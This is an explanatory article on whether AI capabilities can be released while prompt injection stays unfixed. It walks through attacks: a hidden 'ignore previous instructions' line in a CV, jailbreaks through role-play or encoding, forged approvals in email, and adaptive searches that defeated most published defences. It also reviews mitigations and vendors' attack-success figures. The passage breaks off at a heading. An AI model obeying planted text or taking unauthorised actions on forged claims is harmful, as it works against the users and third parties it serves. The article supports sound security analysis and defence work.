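# Preconditions for deploying an AI capability when a known flaw has no fix

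## What does it mean for a flaw to have no fix?

A capability is a specific thing that a product lets its AI do, such as sending email or browsing the web while logged in to a user's accounts. A deployment condition is a requirement that a company must meet before it releases a capability. For most software, the obvious condition is that engineers fix any serious flaw they know of before launch. But some AI products have flaws that nobody knows how to fix. The clearest case is prompt injection, an attack in which an AI model follows instructions in text that its developers meant it only to read. A company with such a product must either wait for a fix that may never come or launch with measures that only lower the risk.

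### A CV with a hidden sentence

Suppose a company sorts job applications with an AI assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a CV arrives as a PDF, the company's software extracts the text and pastes it into a prompt, below an instruction to judge whether the CV meets the job's requirements. The model reads the whole prompt and writes a verdict. One applicant adds a sentence in white text on the white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the software extracts text of any colour, so the hidden sentence goes into the prompt and the model approves the candidate.

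The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which withholds most of its staff's surnames, published in December 2025. Researchers have since built test versions of it. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), the applicant with the white text has worked only as a supermarket cashier and competes for a technical post against a computational linguist with a doctorate.

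Real applicants try it too, though rarely in this form. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruiting firm hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1% of them. More than nine in ten of those held only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, a trick applicants were already using on older screening software in 2019. Fewer than one CV in a thousand contained an outright command, such as "Hire Me".

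A wrongly approved CV may do the company little more harm than a wasted interview. The damage can be much greater when the model is an agent, which takes actions through tools as well as writing text. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a June 2026 conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel said that an injection can now set off a chain of real-world actions and that the underlying problem remained unsolved.

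### Why the model obeys

An LLM breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The model receives the company's instruction and the applicant's CV as a single stream of tokens. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), every token passes through the same attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token should influence what follows. The mechanism does not mark some text as commands and other text as material to examine.

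Developers do label each part of the prompt, using markers that identify it as the developer's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool, and they train the model to give some labels more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to text whose style and label disagreed. Its classifications followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's request was classified as one even under a label that identified it as tool output. If CV screeners work the same way, a hidden sentence that sounds like an order from the recruiter will carry some of the recruiter's authority, whatever its label.

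### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have faced a similar flaw in SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly thirty years to copy or alter whole databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a visitor's record by pasting the name the visitor types into a command such as `SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = 'Smith'`. If a visitor types `Smith' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after `Smith` ends the name early. The rest of the entry becomes part of the command, which then retrieves every record in the table.

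The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the two flaws as similar because in both, an attacker delivers instructions through a channel meant for data. David C agrees, but thinks the resemblance is dangerous because SQL injection has a fix. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's entry separately as the value for that blank. The entry cannot change the command, so engineers do not need to guess what an attacker might type.

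A vulnerability class is a family of weaknesses with one underlying cause. A fix removes that cause, so that no attack of that kind works. In the CV example, the class includes much more than white text. An applicant can also shrink the sentence to one-point type, place it outside the visible page or put it in a layer of the PDF that the screen does not show. *ResumeShield* (2026) treats all these tricks as ways to exploit one condition, which is that untrusted text reaches the channel that carries instructions. Stripping out white text blocks only one of them, and the applicant could even write the sentence in plain black type and hope that no human reads that far.

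LLMs have no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query, whose contents are guaranteed to be treated only as data. Developers have to rely on mitigations, which make attacks rarer or less harmful but leave the cause in place. They can warn the model that the CV is data and never a source of instructions, or replace every space in it with a special character so that all the applicant's text looks different from the company's. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested such measures on four models in *Can AI Judge You?* and found that they could cut how often models followed hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%, though one model kept following them despite both the warning and the special characters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes warnings and labels as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

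Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the mitigations are in place. For the CV sorter, it depends on how often a hidden sentence still works and how much harm results, including to an honest applicant who loses an interview. Roy and colleagues used a fixed list of attacks. Someone who studied the defences and kept adjusting the sentence might succeed more often, so a figure below 6% is not an upper limit.

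Security writers often use "mitigate" for both ideas. David C, for example, writes that parameterised queries "properly" mitigate SQL injection, meaning that they fix it.

A fix also has to reach the products that need it. In March 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and the FBI issued a joint alert about SQL injection after attackers exploited it in a file transfer program, affecting thousands of organisations. Manufacturers were still shipping the defect two decades after it became widely known. David C describes SQL injection as now rare on websites, but only after ten years of breaches had pushed developers towards better defaults. Still, a customer or regulator can write a one-line deployment condition for SQL injection by requiring parameterised queries, whereas nobody can yet write an equivalent condition for prompt injection.

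### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with an older security problem called the confused deputy. Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and customers could tell it where to put debugging output. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

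The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission while carrying out the customer's request. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them separate. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred a redesign in which the customer hands over a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a customer without permission for the billing file would have no such token to give.

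The CV sorter is the same kind of deputy, because it has the recruiter's power to shortlist and processes text from an applicant who lacks that power. But Hardy's remedy requires the program to specify whose authority it is using for each action. An LLM produces its verdict from the recruiter's and applicant's text together, and it cannot reliably separate what each of them wants. This is why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and thinks that they, unlike the classical confused deputy, have no fix.

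David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can steer the model, and to work out the worst that someone could do with direct access to the model's tools. Ordinary code, which an attacker cannot override with a prompt, should then limit what the system can do. Security teams should treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and should distrust vendors who promise to "stop" it. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

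David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper remedy, but this is an expert judgement rather than a proof. The article sets no threshold for tolerable risk, so the company that wants to launch has to decide how much to accept. Even so, a national security agency has written that for some uses the right response to an unfixed flaw may be to leave the LLM out.

### Jailbreaks

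Jailbreaks are a second class of attack with no fix. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output. Suppose the maker of the CV sorter has trained its model to refuse to rank candidates by ethnicity, and a recruiter wants such a ranking. The recruiter might ask the model to play a character who has no objection to doing so, which sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Or the recruiter might put the request in a code that the model can read but that seldom appeared in its safety training, so that the model may understand the request without having learned to refuse it. In 2025, NIST judged that current models remained highly vulnerable to direct attacks of this sort.

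People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the software developer Willison (2024) wrote a post arguing that they are different. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in indirect prompt injection, as in the CV case, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The two can overlap, since an attacker can also plant a jailbreak in a document for someone else's model to read.

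The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters to a company deciding what to require before launch. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the applicant's hidden sentence but not the recruiter's bad instructions, because the recruiter is entitled to instruct the model. An injected agent mostly harms the customer who relied on it, who can sue or leave, while a jailbroken model may harm people who never dealt with the company.

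### Three senses of "no fix"

When a company announces that a flaw cannot be fixed, it may mean any of three things.

Saying that a flaw has no fix may mean that someone has proved a fix impossible. Such proofs exist for prompt injection, but each covers only a particular type of system and definition of success. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves that perfect prevention cannot be guaranteed inside a model that represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way. The theorem does not apply to designs in which a separate program decides which tools may run, and it does not predict how often attacks will succeed.

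More often the company means that nobody knows of a fix. David C's statement makes this claim. New research can make such a claim out of date. LLMON is an attempt to train models to execute only text that carries an explicit tag, and *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes models that take in instructions and user text through separate streams. The claim can also stay true for a long time. Pant and colleagues point to buffer overflows, in which data written into memory ends up running as code. Researchers described the problem in the 1970s, and the industry needed about three decades of changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages to contain it.

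The third possibility is that a fix exists but would make the system much less useful. A company could end prompt injection in its CV sorter by no longer letting the model read CVs, but then the model couldn't sort them. Less drastic fixes have the same drawback. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An agent that lets no outside text affect its actions is safe from a forged approval, but it will also ignore a real one. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text keep only the privileges that person would have. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports his concession that this rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

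Demanding a fix before launch has a different effect in each of these cases. If a proof shows that the design cannot be fixed, the demand amounts to a permanent ban on that design. If nobody knows of a fix, it means a wait of unknown length. If a fix is available but expensive, the company could comply and prefers not to, so "cannot be fixed" describes its business plan more than the technology. Outsiders have the most reason to press for details in this last case, because the company that judges the price too high also profits from the launch.

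The maker of the CV sorter therefore has three options. It can keep the product off the market until someone finds a fix. It can narrow the capability, for instance by having the model assess each qualification separately while a person or a fixed rule draws up the shortlist, a division of work that Roy and colleagues suggest. A hidden sentence could still distort an assessment, but it could no longer get an applicant approved by itself. Or the company can launch the full product with warnings, filters and logs, and accept the remaining risk, some of which falls on applicants who had no say in the decision.

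## Can prompt injection be fixed at all?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the broadest argument that prompt injection can never be fixed, and it does not depend on how LLMs process text. They think that even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would leave agents open to attack, because an attacker can mislead an agent with false information without giving it an instruction.

### An argument for impossibility

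Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. On this theory, whether someone may pass on information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which people share it. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to everything an agent does. In their example of the emailed refund request, payment is proper only if the head of department really gave the approval that the email mentions.

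Their argument has four premises:

1. A useful agent must sometimes act on claims made by people other than its user.
2. For any action, an attacker can write a claim that would make the action proper if it were true.
3. When the agent has to decide, it cannot check every such claim.
4. If the agent cannot check a claim, the true version and the false version look the same to it, so any rule it follows must treat them alike.

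Rejecting unchecked claims therefore blocks some honest requests, and accepting them lets some attacks through. The same problem arises when an attacker gives reasons for an action instead of claiming permission. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. Confirming helps the user if the story is true, but an attacker could have invented it to get the agent to confirm.

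Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this argument informal, but they prove its last step in an appendix. Suppose an agent acts on a particular refund email with probability *p*. The attack succeeds with probability *p* if the approval is forged, and the agent wrongly ignores the approval with probability 1 − *p* if it is genuine. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that acts on one such email in ten will stop 90% of the forgeries but also ignore 90% of the genuine approvals.

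The proof assumes two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Whether a real product ever faces such a pair depends on what it can check. If the finance department records approvals in a database that outsiders cannot alter, the agent can look there and ignore the email's claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but reply that attackers can invent endless kinds of context while each check covers only some of them, so autonomous agents will keep encountering claims they cannot verify. The proof does not establish this prediction about future products.

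The proof also applies to people. A human assistant who couldn't reach the head of department would face the same choice, and companies employ human assistants anyway. The proof rules out an agent that acts alone on unverifiable claims and never errs, but a company could still build an agent that rarely has to rely on such claims.

### False claims in email

To test how existing defences handle false claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, where the sender either claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to reply or merely mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. They ran every email through two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to detect injections.

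The researchers measured the results by AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier rates a random email with a false claim as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The older version of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59. The test was hard because the classifiers were given only the email, not what the user had authorised, and because the researchers had excluded the stock phrases that such classifiers learn to detect. A filter with access to the user's request might do better.

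Training a model to resist injections did not help here. Asked only to summarise the emails, Meta's Llama 3.3 model sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of those with false claims. Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injection, replied to 88%. Both models replied almost as often to the harmless emails, so most of these errors came from ignoring the limits of the user's request rather than believing the false claims.

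The researchers then tested an attacker that could adapt. One model wrote an email designed to make an assistant send a message that its user had not authorised. A second model judged how close the attempt had come, and the first revised the email, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. Fewer than 1% of the original emails had worked on the assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first email worked in 61.4%. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread.

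This assistant was poorly equipped to resist because it could not check whether the user had written the quoted message, and its instructions told it to send emails without asking first. A mail program that marked the user's genuine messages would have exposed the most common forgery. When the researchers told the attacker to persuade without forging quotes, it rarely succeeded against the same model. It had a 79% success rate against GPT-5.2, partly because it broke that rule.

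Clearer limits from the user also reduced unauthorised actions. In 100 threads that mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised one 65% of the time. That fell to 12% when the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, and two other models stopped making the mistake. So the experiments support the argument when an agent has nothing to check a claim against, but they suggest that checks and explicit limits can remove many of the cases the argument relies on.

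### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Most defences try only to stop the model from obeying planted instructions, which is a more modest aim than judging every claim correctly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 such defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks and reported that almost none succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

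In their automated attacks, a program proposed an injection, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. One repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The other, Spotlighting, adds special markers to help the model tell the user's material from the rest, much like the special characters that Roy and colleagues put into CVs. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. It also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, from 2% to 96%. The researchers also tested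 four detectors that screen text separately from the main model, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the untrusted text, so MELON raises an alarm. Attacks that did not account for this check succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it found injections that stayed inactive during the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

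Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how much effort a successful attack takes. A defence that a determined specialist can beat may still stop an opportunist, and they consider detectors useful for this. But none of the 12 defences is a fix, and the earlier near-zero figures were mostly due to the lists used to test them.

Newer models have become much better at resisting standard attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Only 0.2% of its 935 standard injections succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defence. The researchers then disguised the attacker's text as trustworthy data. For example, they formatted part of an email's body so that the model treated it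 as a separate email from someone the user knew. Attacks of this type succeeded 49.1% of the time.

In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a document, and planted an instruction in the document. Some instructions asked for something unrelated to the task. Others asked for a small error in an otherwise proper answer, such as the wrong starting time in a workshop announcement. Every model was more likely to introduce the error than to do the unrelated thing. With three attempts per task, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 3.2% for unrelated goals to 36.7% for errors. Even for the most resistant model, it rose from 0.3% to 9.6%. Gong and colleagues had not tuned their attacks to any of the models.

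### Designs that limit the agent

Another approach is to accept that an attacker may fool the model and build the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind it. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

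- In the action-selector design, the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. Planted text in the results cannot reach it, but the model cannot use what it finds.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. An injection cannot add an action, though it can still change the content of an email the agent was going to send.
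- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A malicious document can distort the answer about itself and nothing else.
- In the dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
- In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted text arrives.
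- In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's own words before the model composes its reply. This helps when the user is the attacker, for instance a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose a user asks for today's schedule to be emailed to their boss, John Doe. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

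1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, tidies up the entries and emails the result to John Doe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the language of these programs as a restricted subset of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program reaches the tidying step, the interpreter passes the calendar entries to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer under a name such as `schedule`. The planning model can refer to `schedule` in its program but never sees the contents.
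4. The interpreter tags each stored value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending calendar entries to anyone outside the company.

Suppose an attacker sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward all their emails. The quarantined model may well try to obey, but it has no tool for forwarding emails, and the program contains no such step. At most, the model can return false or misleading text, which then goes to John Doe. The tags record whose material the program is using at each step, which is information Hardy's compiler lacked.

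The protection has gaps even in theory. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's creators did not try to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary. They also showed that information can leak from CaMeL indirectly, for instance when an attacker triggers an error whose occurrence reveals something private.

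### How many tasks the agent can still do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each design but do not measure them. Other researchers have since measured how many tasks agents can complete with CaMeL and with Progent. Progent is a lighter design that leaves the agent unchanged and checks every tool call against rules about what the task requires.

| Design and test | Tasks done without the design | Tasks done with it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
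|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, its creators' figures as cited by Narisetty and colleagues | 84% | 77% | None of the type it covers |
| CaMeL at its strictest setting against disguised data, Choi and colleagues | 86.5% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Progent against disguised data, Choi and colleagues | 86.5% | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| Progent on a small model against an adaptive attack, Narisetty and colleagues | 45.2% | 25.8% | 2.6% |

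In CaMeL's own evaluation, the guarantee reduced the share of tasks completed by seven percentage points. The reduction was far larger when Choi and colleagues tested whether CaMeL could stop disguised data as well as planted instructions. When the two models were isolated but no policy restricted how data could flow, 25.0% of these attacks succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values and the program then used them. At the normal setting, 23.1% succeeded, which the researchers traced to a bug in CaMeL's code that dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. The guarantee covers CaMeL's design, so bugs in the code a company ships can still let attacks through. The strictest setting, which also tracks indirect influences on each value, stopped every attack but left the agent able to do little more than a third of the tasks.

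Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen after each click to decide what to do next, and CaMeL's planning model must not see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) got round this by having the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks in AgentDojo.

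An unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks. The protected version completed 28% of them on the first attempt, and 57% when the researchers allowed five attempts and counted a task as done if any of them worked. In practice, someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked.

An attacker could not add steps to these programs but could influence which branch ran, a technique that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a banner on one page and delete a file on another. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each choice, but found attacks that got past both checks.

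Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has yet put designs of this type through the standard adaptive testing that broke the 12 earlier defences. Their own test of Progent is a small start, using a weak model and a single handwritten attack. That attack did slightly worse than the standard one, which they concede may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

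### A definition that a useful agent can meet

To claim that a capability is secure, a company needs a definition of security that a useful agent can satisfy. One classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant would fail this requirement because its job is to tell people when its user is free.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if anything an attacker can learn from it could also have been learned from the twin. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who plants an instruction to send the calendar gains nothing, because a meeting request would have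 produced the same reply. If the attacker instead obtains a password reset code, which the twin would never send, the agent is insecure.

Dongol's main result concerns a fence, a control that takes tools away from the agent. If the fence permanently removes every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. If the agent instead reads an attacker's email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, the injection can act before the tool is removed. Dongol checked the proofs in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle, a program that verifies every logical step.

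The theorem assumes that each injection triggers at most one tool call, that the model's decision about when to obey does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. The definition covers only leaks of the user's data, so an injection that deleted files without revealing anything would not count. A system that blocked every action would also satisfy the definition, which is why Dongol says that task completion needs a separate check. An assistant that has to reply to an email after reading it cannot work under this defense.

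### Narrow capabilities and general agents

The CV sorter is narrow enough to protect. In a design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model reads each CV and fills in a form with fixed entries, such as years of experience. A later step that never sees the CVs then ranks the applicants from the forms. A hidden sentence can still inflate the applicant's own entries, as an ordinary lie could, but it cannot change other applicants' entries or make the system do anything except rank. The model is as easy to confuse as before, but planted text can no longer lead to a harmful action. For this capability, that amounts to a fix against planted instructions, though not against false entries. The company gives up some convenience, because a written comparison of the best candidates could again contain whatever an applicant got the model to put in the form.

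Such a capability can be protected if someone can settle the list of possible actions before the agent reads anything an attacker may have written. This is possible for ranking CVs or sending a schedule to a named person, but not for a request such as "deal with my inbox", because the emails determine what needs doing. Many useful tasks fall in between. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar, the plan can include the calendar step, but the email's sender decides whether it runs and what it adds. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

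Asking the user to approve each sensitive action, the usual answer for these tasks, works less well than it sounds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve things they should not. When Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents that ask for approval, the agents explained their requests using the forged data, so a malicious command looked like a fix from the project's own maintainer. Approval protects the user better when it is specific. Dongol shows that if Alice approves only the use of the email tool, an injection can use up her approval on a message containing her private data, whereas approving the exact text prevents the injection from sending anything else.

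None of this work offers a fix for general agents, which choose each action as they go. Dongol's definition excludes them because they have no fixed plan for the twin to follow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees with the current type of language model. A future model that truly separated instructions from data would stop planted commands, but it could still accept a forged approval. Requiring a fix before launching a general agent therefore amounts to banning it for the foreseeable future. Narrow capabilities can often meet the same requirement now, if the company accepts a product that does less.

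## How much risk remains after mitigation?

Any general agent launched today carries some residual risk. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed in a test. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents they release with new models to describe their testing. The rates vary greatly with the safeguards, the attacker's skill and the number of tries allowed.

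### A browser agent in May 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, which clicks through websites on a user's behalf. Professional attackers had searched for injections that worked on an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic then tried those injections on Opus 4.8 in 129 simulated web environments, with ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without the added safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

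Attack success rates are higher when counted by environment. Without safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, that fell to 3.9% (5 of 129). Anthropic left out injections that the model never saw, so these rates apply once an agent has opened a hostile page and do not measure the risk of an ordinary browsing session.

The attackers had adapted to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic concedes that the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The technology news site VentureBeat described the attacker as adapting in real time, which might suggest that it adapted to Opus 4.8. VentureBeat also points out that the safeguards come with Anthropic's own products, so a company that builds its own agent on the bare model should not assume that the lower rate of 0.5% applies to it.

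The safeguards helped less in other kinds of work. On coding tasks, they cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09%. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, the share fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%. An attacker with 200 tries succeeded in about half of the 14 screen-based scenarios with or without the safeguards.

### Newer models and a stronger attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a large improvement on the same 129 environments. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and none succeeded in auto mode. In auto mode, an attack has to get past both detectors that look for injections in what the model reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, Anthropic's *System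 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported similar results on a revised set of 110 environments, where 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded in auto mode.

None of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but some risk could remain. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.27%, at 95% confidence. But the ten attempts in each environment are not independent, and counting each environment as a single trial raises the limit to about 2.7% of environments. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the testers did not try.

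Anthropic's coding tests show how much a new kind of attack can matter. In these tests, Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, gets 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. In the September tests, an older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same model and scenarios. Anthropic's detectors reduced that to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 with the detectors on, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

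Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. These differences are a fair reason not to expect a 90% rate in practice. They are less reassuring for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on it.

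The Fable 5.1 results also show that one safeguard can weaken another. When a classifier flags a request as possible dangerous hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. Shade's attacks on coding tasks often triggered this switch, and all the successful ones worked against Opus 4.8, so testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

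### Figures from other companies

OpenAI reports robustness scores, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) lists 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, meaning about 2.9% of the test attacks succeeded, and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. CellCog, an AI research blog, drew both scores from its reading of OpenAI's October system card. Sol scored 99.99% against hostile commands typed by the user.

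Comparing that 2.9% with Anthropic's 0.5% or 31.5% doesn't show whether Claude is safer, because each company chose its own attacks and tasks, and a model that faces easier attacks gets a better score. Even one model's scores can differ widely between tests. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score when attacks came through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as email, but scored 0.910 when they came through function calls, which let an agent use other software.

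TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in later tests with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. About 0.05% of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but the rate was higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports that the more recent GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better, but that result does not measure how often planted instructions work.

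Google and Meta have published less information that a buyer could use. VentureBeat found no success rate for prompt injection attacks in the launch documents for Google's Gemini 3. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 53.6% of the time against the older Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0. Meta tested LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that developers can put around a model, on the public AgentDojo tasks. The guardrails cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

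The closest thing to a common test is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It uses attacks from public competitions to estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries. In the September results, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 tries was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and 53%. On an earlier version of the benchmark in July, the figures were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

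These gaps are large enough to suggest a real difference, but the comparison was not controlled. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested other companies' models as released to the public, with whatever safeguards they include. Models that people had attacked directly also tend to do worse, because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic tries to correct for this by leaving such models out of its results.

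| Model or safeguard | Test | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger Shade, detectors on | Scenarios with a success in 200 tries | 36 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Attacks resisted | 97.13% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan's benchmark | Chance of a success within 15 tries | 9.2% |
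| Meta's LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 1.75% |

### Independent tests

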